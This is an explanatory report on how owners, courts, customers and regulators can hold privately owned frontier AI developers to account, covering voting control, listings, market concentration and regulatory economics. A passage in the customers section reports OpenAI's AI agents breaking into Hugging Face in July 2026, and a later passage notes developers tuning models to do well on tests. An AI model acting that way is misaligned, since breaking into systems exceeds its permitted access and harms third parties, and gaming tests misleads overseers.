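# Accountability of Privately Owned Frontier AI Developers to Owners and Regulators

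## Owners, regulators and the question of accountability

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. All of them are privately owned, meaning that they belong to investors, founders or a foundation rather than the state. They decide how to build their models, how much safety testing to do before releasing them and who may use them. Many people and businesses depend on those decisions. *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, an opinion piece by Moini from before SpaceX listed its shares, put OpenAI alone at 910 million weekly users and more than a million client organisations. It adds that when OpenAI's services failed for about twelve hours on 10 June 2025, customer-service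 tools that other businesses had built on its models also broke.

Shareholders can usually vote out a company's directors or sue them. At several frontier developers, most shareholders have very little of this power because founders or a special body hold the deciding votes. Customers have contracts with the company, but the wider public does not. The main outside check is therefore the regulator, a public agency with legal power to set rules for a company, inspect it and punish it. Whether regulators can do this job well enough is uncertain, and depends partly on what the people who control these companies want.

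### What it takes to hold a company to account

In politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good, from openness to courteous service. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which discusses the institutions of the European Union, proposes a narrower definition. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, and the forum can question it, judge it and expose it to consequences.

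Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Actors who expect a bad verdict often change course before it comes, so few penalties may mean either that the forum is weak or that actors fear it. Publishing information is not enough, because a company can release a long safety report without anybody having the standing to question it or act on it. The forum does not have to impose penalties itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can often only make recommendations, and a parliament then applies the pressure. An outside tester with no power over an AI company could work the same way, provided that somebody with power reads the findings.

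Public bodies owe an account because they exercise public authority, but a company owes one only where a law, a contract or its own promise requires it. The company can usually withdraw a promise. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and insists more bluntly on its last part, the sanction, without which there is no accountability. Kun illustrates this with Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the whole body could enforce redress by arms. The barons faced a ruler strong enough to refuse. Kun sees the same difficulty with AI, and adds that the forum knows much less than the party it is questioning.

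### Who could impose the consequences

Company law relies first on shareholders to hold a company accountable. Owner voice is their power to change its decisions by voting, electing directors or suing. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, wants votes to match shareholdings. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) argued that a single class of voting shares keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. SpaceX did not adopt that structure. Citing an earlier letter from the overseers of several funds, Fortune (2026) reported that only votes Elon Musk himself controls can remove him from his posts, and that shareholders must take their claims to arbitration.

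Still, shareholders with a full say would be poorly placed to protect the public, because they mostly ask about returns, and a delay that protects other people costs them money. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic, where new pressure for profits will test the company's founding commitment to put humanity's benefit first. Weak shareholder influence therefore frees the people in charge from owners who might hurry them as well as from owners who might restrain them.

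Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving for a rival. Kun gives the example of networking equipment, whose makers submit their products for testing because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that connects to only some devices. Car makers accept inspection because the law requires it. Kun judges neither kind of pressure strong enough yet to make AI products reliably accountable. Part of the trouble is that rivals cannot win customers by pointing to a fault they cannot see. At a conference on 18 November 2026 an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He replied that he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Customers leaving also does nothing for people who never bought anything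 but are harmed anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software, and customers cancelling their subscriptions would not have undone the break-in.

That incident reached the courts in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for failing to contain experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Courts have far more power than customers because they can compel a company to produce evidence and to pay. But they mostly act after the harm, and only when someone with the right to sue does so. The plaintiff here was a public official, so courts and public enforcement overlap more than listing them as separate forums suggests.

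Where its statute allows, a regulator can require regular reports from a company, inspect it before anything goes wrong and order it to stop an activity, all without waiting for an injured person to sue. But a regulator can also fail without anyone noticing. One way is regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the firms it oversees more than the public. Capture can happen without bribery, because each rule matters a great deal to the firms and little to any one citizen, the agency may have to learn the technology from the companies it inspects, and its staff may hope to work for them later. A captured agency can keep questioning companies and collecting their reports without ever imposing consequences that matter to them.

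*No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI systems in use, draws on interviews and identifies enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck. It also warns against relying on punishment alone, since heavy sanctions can discourage companies from disclosing problems. Interviews are fairly weak evidence for either claim, but both fit the older theory.

### Owning, controlling and listing

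"Private company" can mean one that is privately owned, meaning not owned by a government, or one that is privately held, meaning privately owned and also not listed on an exchange. Google is privately owned, but anyone can buy shares in its parent company, Alphabet, on an exchange. OpenAI is privately held, as are the food companies Cargill and Mars. Because privately held companies are unlisted, they have few duties to disclose information to the public.

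The people who control a company may also own little of it. A controller is the person or group whose votes decide a company's affairs, whatever share of the profits they own. Usually, the company sells the public shares that carry one vote or none, while the founders keep shares that carry many. The founders can then sell most of the company and still win every election. In the preliminary prospectus in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes and could decide any matter that needed shareholder approval. Anthropic has gone further in one respect, because its founders' majority comes from a special share with no claim on profits, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. But a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so it is arguable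 who the controller is.

Fining a company with a controlling shareholder also punishes shareholders who could never have changed the decision, because the fine comes out of the company's funds and every shareholder bears part of it. The controller loses only in proportion to his or her own stake.

In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead objects that unequal votes in effect silence public investors, but concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. Ordinary voting rights would therefore not guarantee good oversight of an AI developer.

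OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must, under the Delaware Code, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. This form gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives outsiders little power to make them do so, because under the statute directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Shareholders may also find it hard to hold directors to account. In July 2026, some shareholders lost a case over the sale of a public benefit corporation (*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026) because they had not pleaded enough to overcome a statutory protection for directors.

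As of early December 2026, OpenAI remains unlisted. It applied confidentially for a listing in June and now aims for the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, listed in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November in what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes as the biggest offering in history. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, and their founders keep voting control.

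Listing on a stock exchange changes what outsiders know about a company much more than what they can decide. This is because American securities law requires a listed company to publish audited accounts, important contracts, executives' pay and its main risks, while the company's own charter sets how many votes each share carries. The exchanges accept unequal voting rights, and Nasdaq even exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group has most of the votes, from some of its rules on independent directors.

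Public filings do give outsiders more information. Anthropic's filings showed that the company took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and had committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The prospectus also has dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility that people lose control of AI. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) had to rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter for OpenAI's revenue at the end of November.

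A company can come under the reporting rules without listing, once it has enough shareholders. Moini proposes adding triggers based on a company's size and reach, but says this would not amount to a safety regime. Investors need to know what might lose them money, which overlaps with what a safety regulator needs to know but omits much of it. Anthropic's prospectus was already public when Altman said he could not tell whether the company's methods were safe. As a competitor, he had reasons to say so, but a prospectus would not have settled the question.

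Altman has also defended keeping OpenAI private. In September he ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November he added that some things are easier to handle as a private company (Askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*). He may be right that public markets would punish caution. But a private OpenAI would also be freer to be less careful, and fewer people would hear about it.

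### Can regulators govern these companies, and do the controllers' aims differ?

Two questions recur throughout this subject. The first is whether a regulator can find out what a privately owned frontier developer is doing, judge it competently, impose a consequence large enough to change its behaviour, and stay independent while doing so. The second is whether the people who control these developers want something different from what their companies' regulated duties require. A regulated duty is an obligation that a law or a regulator imposes and that the company must meet even when it costs money.

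How capable a regulator needs to be depends partly on what a company's controllers want. If they want roughly what the rules require, a middling regulator may do well enough, since its work is mostly to catch mistakes. If they do not, the same regulator faces an opponent that knows the technology better and chooses what to show. Controllers' motives can also change. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The founders' votes help to protect that promise as long as the founders believe in it, but if they stopped believing in it, those votes would also protect them from ordinary shareholders who still did.

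Direct evidence is limited because frontier developers are new and the rules for them are even newer, so much of the evidence has to come from other sources. Market data can show whether customers have alternatives, and therefore how much power developers have that needs checking. Economic theory can predict how a firm behaves when its owner and its regulator want different things, but only under assumptions that may not hold for AI. Comparisons of ownership in other regulated industries test whether some kinds of owner comply better than others under similar rules. Case histories of privately held infrastructure show step by step how oversight failed, but they are biased because people mostly write about disasters. Field experiments on inspectors and auditors come closest to proving cause and effect, but only on narrow questions such as whether it matters who pays the auditor.

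Company filings and statutes show who holds which formal powers and duties, but they show much less about how anyone uses those powers or carries out those duties. The closest thing to direct evidence of developers' motives is what they did when safety cost them money, and much of that record comes from the companies themselves.

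## How much control a few developers have over frontier AI

People who want close regulation of frontier developers often compare them to monopolies. Strictly speaking, a monopoly is a market with one seller. One or a few firms have monopoly-like control when they can set the terms of access to something others need and cannot soon replace. Whether frontier developers have this control depends on how few they are and how quickly customers or rivals could find or build a substitute.

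### The natural monopoly test

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all the demand more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, because laying a second set of pipes under the same street would cost a lot without supplying any more water. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists natural monopoly among the features that have historically led American lawmakers to treat a business as a utility.

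Frontier AI is a plausible candidate for natural monopoly because training a model is expensive and answering each request is cheap. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending roughly triples every year. On that trend, a model trained in 2026 would cost just under $4 billion. For illustration, suppose training costs $4 billion and serving a million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill, costs $2. The serving cost and the levels of demand below are invented.

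| Demand (millions of tokens) | Firms | Training | Serving | Total | Average cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | One | $4bn | $4bn | $8bn | $4.00 |
| 2 billion | Two | $8bn | $4bn | $12bn | $6.00 |
| 20 billion | One | $4bn | $40bn | $44bn | $2.20 |
| 20 billion | Two | $8bn | $40bn | $48bn | $2.40 |

One firm is cheaper at either level of demand because two firms pay for training twice. But the extra cost of a second firm falls from 50% to 9% as demand grows tenfold.

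This proves less than it seems to, because any product with a large one-off cost and a small cost per copy passes the test. Video games pass it, and many firms sell them. The test also assumes that the two models are interchangeable, but a customer might gladly pay 9% more for a choice of supplier or for better code. Finally, it treats training as something a firm does once, when a developer has to train new models constantly to keep up, and each round gives rivals a chance to overtake it.

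The number of developers the market can support depends on how much revenue is left to pay for training. At a price of $5 per million tokens, $3 is left over. The smaller market then yields $6 billion, which covers one developer's training but not two. The larger market yields $60 billion, enough for fifteen. If training also costs ten times as much, the larger market can support only one. Korinek and Vipra write that rising costs push the market towards natural monopoly while rising demand pushes it the other way, and they could not tell which effect would be stronger.

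Forecasts of market concentration in frontier AI have proved unreliable. The first draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft received 69% of spending on generative AI. By September 2024, fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4.

The $5 price may be generous, too. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of serving the models. If so, developers don't recover the cost of training and depend on investors' money. Many online platforms went through a similar period of entry and heavy losses, after which most firms left and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI lacks one cause of that outcome, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. But according to Financial Times figures repeated in Freedom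 Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against $567 million for Anthropic. If investors stopped funding such losses, some sellers could leave the market even if customers still liked their products.

### Market shares and what customers can do

Some of the most current data on business customers come from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for other companies. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the former xAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Since only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, about half of all the buyers. Sharing so many customers forces the two companies to compete harder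 than they would if their customers were separate.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index only in April 2026, after quadrupling its share in a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The same article warns that the index counts how many firms pay a developer, not how much they spend, and that Ramp's clients are mostly American. Spending figures suggest that a few developers receive most of the money. The website State of AI reports an estimate by the venture firm Menlo Ventures that in late 2025 Anthropic had 40% of what large organisations spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the ranking needs some caution, but that interest is unlikely to account for the three firms' combined share of 88%.

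A high market share does not by itself show that a firm has power over its customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient firms win business. Whether a firm has that power also depends on how one defines the market. Many companies sell a model that can draft an email, but very few sell one that can find unknown flaws in an operating system, and for a few months there may be only one.

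Customers' ability to leave is a more direct test of developers' control, but the evidence conflicts. Ramp (2026) reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, and its economist, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called the cost of moving between the two companies' coding tools "minimal". But *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed over a month, and 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

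Both can be true, because a programmer can open a different coding assistant tomorrow, whereas a company that has built a customer-service system around one model has also built prompts, tests and tools to suit it. PayPal told Marshall that it had cut back on fine-tuning (training a model further on one's own examples) because it has to redo the work for each new model. The survey probably understates the difficulty, since its 70% excludes companies that found a swap too daunting to attempt. Sitaraman calls a supplier a "functional monopoly" if its customers would find it this hard to switch, even when there are other sellers. On Marshall's numbers, this kind of hold usually lasts weeks or months, which is long enough to matter in an emergency, such as a developer withdrawing a model at short notice.

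The largest customers also have some leverage. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* concludes that the two developers' contract terms are "not particularly restrictive" and often include discounts, based on conversations with businesses that had signed or seen such contracts. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the businesses that chose to talk.

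Prices have fallen as well. Korinek and Vipra record that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under eighteen months while its models improved, so the price of a fixed level of capability fell even faster. In November 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the version it replaced. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month, but this is less informative because it combines price cuts with customers moving to cheaper models. Even a monopolist would usually lower its prices when its costs fell, so cheaper AI does not by itself prove competition. The timing of the price declines is more suggestive of competition. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no broad price cuts in July 2026, when American developers had not yet visibly lost customers to cheap Chinese models. By October, Ramp Economics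 Lab was reporting price declines for frontier models.

### Money, chips and entry

New companies can still enter the AI market, but training a frontier model is much harder than selling a small specialised one. Jev, a cheap model for specific business tasks, recently reached 1% of the firms on Ramp within a month, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*. xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within seventeen months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as proof that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum". That sum keeps growing, and some smaller developers have already given up. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of one of them, Inflection AI, alongside a $650 million licensing deal.

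Developers depend on a chip industry that is even more concentrated than their own. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres, though its share may have changed since. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) still found this dependence in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC supply Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing to developers. Cen and colleagues warn that the public record omits private deals, so the map may miss some of the most important dependencies.

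Some of the cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing also invest in them. Amazon and Alphabet have both put money into Anthropic, and Alphabet competes with it through Google. A developer that looks dominant to its customers may therefore depend on a rival for computing, and often has to commit to buying it years ahead. This dependence limits what a developer can do but gives the public little protection, because a cloud company wants to be paid and has no particular reason to ask about safety.

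### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

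A seven-week lead does not amount to a monopoly, but the figure is for individual models, and a company can lead for longer by overtaking its own model. In Epoch AI's later list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and o3-pro replaced o3. Turnover among companies is therefore slower than turnover among models, and it takes place within a small group. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This concentration could make accountability easier, because a single country's law could reach every company that has led so far.

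Open-weight models also erode the leading developers' advantage. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without permission. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap does not seem to be closing.

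Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an open model would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, which makes those models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its estimate may be somewhat too high, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. A lag of four to eight months seems reasonable. Businesses take even longer to switch to open models. Frank Nagle, who studies open models, told MIT Sloan that companies could save an estimated $25 billion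 a year by using them, not counting the cost of switching.

### Sole control of a particular system

A developer can control a model completely without dominating any market. It keeps the model's weights on its own computers, customers send in requests, and it can refuse any customer or type of request. Other companies may sell similar models, but they cannot give anyone access to that one.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to technology and cybersecurity firms it had selected. The model had found serious security flaws in nearly every operating system during testing, and Anthropic wanted to keep it away from malicious hackers. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reports that Anthropic briefed government agencies and that the US Treasury was seeking access, while the company and the government were in a legal dispute. Companies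 that protect water, energy and transport systems did not appear to be well represented in the group, though some were asking to join. OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers.

These may well have been good decisions, since a head start gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers find them. But Anthropic drew up the list itself, and Axios mentions no agency that had to approve it. A water company left off the list had no obvious place to appeal. Competition would not have helped the company, because only Anthropic could sell it Mythos Preview.

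Private control of a capability ends only when someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model. If another closed developer builds one, two companies decide who may use the capability instead of one, and both may refuse. By Epoch's figures, a rival typically catches up within weeks or a few months, and an open equivalent appears within four to eight months. Epoch's index averages many skills, so hacking ability could spread faster or slower than these figures suggest. A developer can also use its model before release, a period that outside rankings don't cover.

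Korinek and Vipra describe how the lead could stop changing hands if the developer with the best internal model used it to build the next one sooner, and so pulled steadily further ahead. Up to June 2026, there was no sign in the turnover that any developer had done this. Unless that happens, the market data support calling frontier AI an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, in which customers have real if sometimes awkward alternatives. "Monopoly-like" better describes the newest systems, each of which its developer controls alone for weeks to months. This period starts again with every release, so a regulator that takes a year to reach a decision will usually be ruling on a capability that is already public.

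## What economic theory predicts for a firm with owners and a regulator

Economists developed their models of regulated private firms mostly with utilities, prisons and banks in mind. Several of the models' assumptions fit AI developers badly, and sometimes this makes the problem worse than the models predict.

### Managers with two masters

*Privatization and Incentives* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) compares a state-owned firm with a regulated private firm. The private firm's managers answer to both shareholders, who want profit, and a regulator, who wants low prices or some other public benefit. Each side uses rewards and penalties to influence the managers, without taking account of how its scheme affects the other side.

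Suppose the managers find a way to save $100. The regulator lets the firm keep $50 and gives customers the rest through lower prices. The shareholders pay the managers a fifth of what the firm keeps, or $10. If the regulator lets the firm keep $80 instead, the managers' reward rises to only $16. Customers give up $30 to raise the managers' reward by $6, so the regulator has little reason to let the firm keep more. Shareholders also have less reason to pay bigger bonuses, because part of the extra savings goes to customers. The regulator and the shareholders therefore each offer weaker incentives than they would choose together, and the managers put in less effort.

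Here the owners and the regulator both want lower costs, but they may want opposite things on safety. For example, a regulator might fine a developer's managers for releasing a model before testing it, while shareholders pay them a bonus for releasing it before a rival does, which would offset part of the fine.

Laffont and Tirole found that either state or private ownership could be better. Managers of a state-owned firm invest too little because the government can redirect the assets they build up to its own social goals.

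The model also requires shareholders who can reward and punish managers. This fits a listed utility better than a developer whose founder is both its controlling owner and its chief executive. Ordinary shareholders at such a developer have little power over the chief executive. They therefore interfere less with the regulator's incentives, but those incentives have to influence a founder who has his or her own aims.

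### What the firm knows and the regulator does not

A regulator usually knows less about a firm's costs than the firm does. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best policy for a regulator in this position.

In a simple example, a monopolist's cost is either $10 or $14 a unit, and only the firm knows which. The regulator asks the firm for its cost and sets the price equal to the answer. The firm is expected to sell 50 units at $14, so if its cost is $10, it can claim $14 and make $4 a unit, or $200. The regulator can prevent this lie only by letting an honest low-cost firm earn at least $200. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing more than the regulator.

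The regulator can reduce the rent by making any firm that reports high costs charge more. If such a firm sells only 30 units, a low-cost firm gains only $120 by lying, so the regulator can allow an honest low-cost firm $120 instead of $200. But if the firm's costs really are high, its customers pay too much and buy too little. Baron and Myerson's optimal policy balances the rent against this loss, using prices and subsidies that depend on the reported cost. They point out that the regulator could instead give the firm the entire benefit that society gets from the product and let it set the price. The firm would then choose the efficient price out of self-interest, but it would also keep all the gains.

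AI regulators mostly don't set prices, but a developer can similarly hide how much a safeguard costs and how well it works. If a regulator excuses companies from any test that is too expensive, a developer that could run the test for $50 million has a reason to claim that it would cost $500 million. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends Baron and Myerson's model to a firm that also chooses the quality of its product. In the extended model, quality is lower when the regulator does not know the firm's costs. If safety is treated as a kind of quality, the public gets less safety and also loses money when the regulator lacks this information.

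Auditing helps the regulator. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that audits a firm when it reports high costs, and orders a refund if the true costs are lower than the report led it to expect. The AI equivalent would be to scrutinize a developer most closely when it calls a safeguard impractical. There is also a case for simpler rules. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies a regulator that cannot pay subsidies, and gives conditions under which a simple price cap is the best it can do. By analogy, an agency that cannot pay developers for honesty might do better with one firm limit than with an elaborate menu of exemptions, but nobody has proved that the result extends from prices to safety limits.

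Baron and Myerson assume that the firm knows its own costs exactly. A frontier AI developer, however, may not know how dangerous its model is. It then has no private information about the danger to profit from, but it may have a reason not to test for it, since any test could produce evidence that a regulator or a court later demands. An audit of what the company knows would not reveal dangers it never tested for, so the regulator would have to require the testing.

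### Cutting what the rules do not mention

Even a regulator that knows all the costs cannot write a rule for everything. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from this problem and applies it to private prisons. A government can specify the number of beds in its contract but cannot foresee every change the prison's manager might make, such as hiring cheaper guards. Without breaching the contract, the manager can put effort into cutting costs, which damages quality, or into improving quality, which raises costs.

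Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, so a private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. Effort *e* put into cutting costs, measured in dollars, saves *c(e)* and does *b(e)* of damage to quality. Society gains *c(e) − b(e) − e*, so the cutting should stop when one more dollar of effort saves just one dollar plus the extra damage it does. The private owner gains *c(e) − e*, which leaves out the damage, and so keeps cutting until one more dollar of effort saves just one dollar.

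Suppose a firm's first cost cut takes $1 million of effort, saves $4 million and does $2 million of damage to others. The owner gains $3 million and society as a whole gains $1 million. A second cut also takes $1 million of effort, but saves $1.5 million and does $1 million of damage. The owner makes this cut too, because it adds $500,000 to the owner's gain, but society loses $500,000.

The private owner also does too little to improve quality, because the government has to agree to pay for any improvement and, in the model, the two split the gain equally. A state employee does no better, and usually does worse. The government must approve changes, which stops harmful cost cuts, but it can also replace the employee who thought of an improvement and keep much of the benefit. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less but may be of higher or lower quality. They favour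 public ownership most clearly where cost-cutting does a lot of damage and there is little room for improvement, or where state employees already have good incentives to make improvements.

This is a model of contracting, but Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. A rule might require a developer to test whether a new AI model would help someone build a weapon, but it can hardly specify how experienced the testers must be or how hard they must try. A developer that replaces its best testers with a smaller and cheaper team still complies. If the developer needed the regulator's consent for such changes, the regulator would have some of the power that public ownership gives a government in the contracting model, but this would also slow down useful changes.

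Separating ownership from management does not remove the incentive to make harmful cost cuts, because owners and managers can share the savings and ignore the damage. Competition can remove it if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among many suppliers. A private firm then loses revenue with every harmful cut, and Hart and colleagues find that its incentives are exactly right. This suggests that AI developers have good reason not to skimp on coding ability, since programmers soon notice when a coding model gets worse. Developers have a weaker incentive to prevent a model from becoming slightly more likely to help someone attack a third party, because customers have much less reason to notice or care.

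The model may be too favorable to private ownership when applied to AI. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cut never exceeds the money saved. They acknowledge that this rules out cases such as a prison that saves a little on training guards and causes far more harm. Dropping a cheap safeguard from a powerful AI system could well be another such case. They also assume that the government can see how good the service is, even if it could not prove this in court, but an AI regulator may not see the cut or the damage until something goes wrong.

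Their analysis first assumes that the government acts for the public, and its conclusions change when they drop that assumption. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe, while politicians who want to reward public-sector unions privatise too little. The model also assumes that nobody can run out of money, which is probably its least realistic assumption for large accidents.

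### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

If a firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, its owners would want the right amount of safety without any regulator. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why this fails when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since $30,000 is all a court can take. Shavell's industrial example is an electric company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

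Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI developer can spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $1,000 billion of harm, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion. The safeguard reduces the public's expected loss by 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion a year, which is well above its $2 billion cost. It reduces the developer's own expected loss by 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the developer is on average $1 billion a year better off without it.

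A regulator can change this choice by punishing the failure to take care instead of waiting for the accident. If it catches a developer without the safeguard 20% of the time, the expected penalty is a fifth of the fine, so the fine must be at least $5 billion to outweigh the $1 billion saving. A developer with $100 billion can pay $5 billion but not $1,000 billion, which is the main advantage of safety regulation over liability in the example. Statutes cap most fines, though, so a regulator may not be able to impose one that large.

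Better inspection is a substitute for bigger fines. If the chance of detection is 50%, a $2 billion fine is enough to deter the firm, but at 5% the fine must be $20 billion. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for using one label both for injurers who cannot pay and for injurers whom nobody catches. The two problems need different remedies, because catching more offenders does not help a court collect money that a firm does not have.

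The required fine also depends on what the developer believes, and it is larger for a developer that underestimates the risk than for a greedy one that estimates it correctly. Suppose a developer's managers think the chance of an accident is only 0.2% and that the safeguard would halve it. They expect the safeguard to save only $100 million in losses, so with a 20% chance of detection, the fine must be at least $9.5 billion.

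The result in this example depends heavily on the $100 billion limit. A developer with $200 billion to lose would break even on the safeguard, and one with $900 billion to lose would come out ahead by paying for it. The most valuable developers are worth far more than $100 billion, and Alphabet is worth more than $1,000 billion. An accident that wiped out a developer's shares would punish the owners even if the victims could not collect any of that value. These firms therefore have more reason to be careful than Shavell's electric company. The theory predicts too little safety mainly for accidents that cause harm worth several times the firm's value, or that nobody would trace back to the firm.

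The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. If courts regard the $2 billion safeguard as due care, buying it removes the developer's whole expected liability, which is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. The developer is then indifferent, and would buy the safeguard if it had slightly more to lose. Shavell proves more generally that negligence induces proper care from firms with fewer assets than strict liability requires. But courts must know what proper care is, and for frontier models there is little settled practice to compare a developer with. If the developer thinks a court would fail to detect its negligence half the time, its expected liability falls to $1 billion and it again declines to buy the safeguard.

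Shavell treats care as non-monetary, so it does not reduce what a court can take. van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, note that this is unrealistic for firms. Victims can no longer claim money that a firm has spent on safety, so a firm near bankruptcy spends partly at their expense. Other economists have shown that such a firm can then take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens where precautions reduce only the size of an accident and not its likelihood. In the example, the correction is worth only $20 million to the developer and doesn't change its decision, because the $2 billion would be unavailable to victims only in the 1% of years when the accident still happened.

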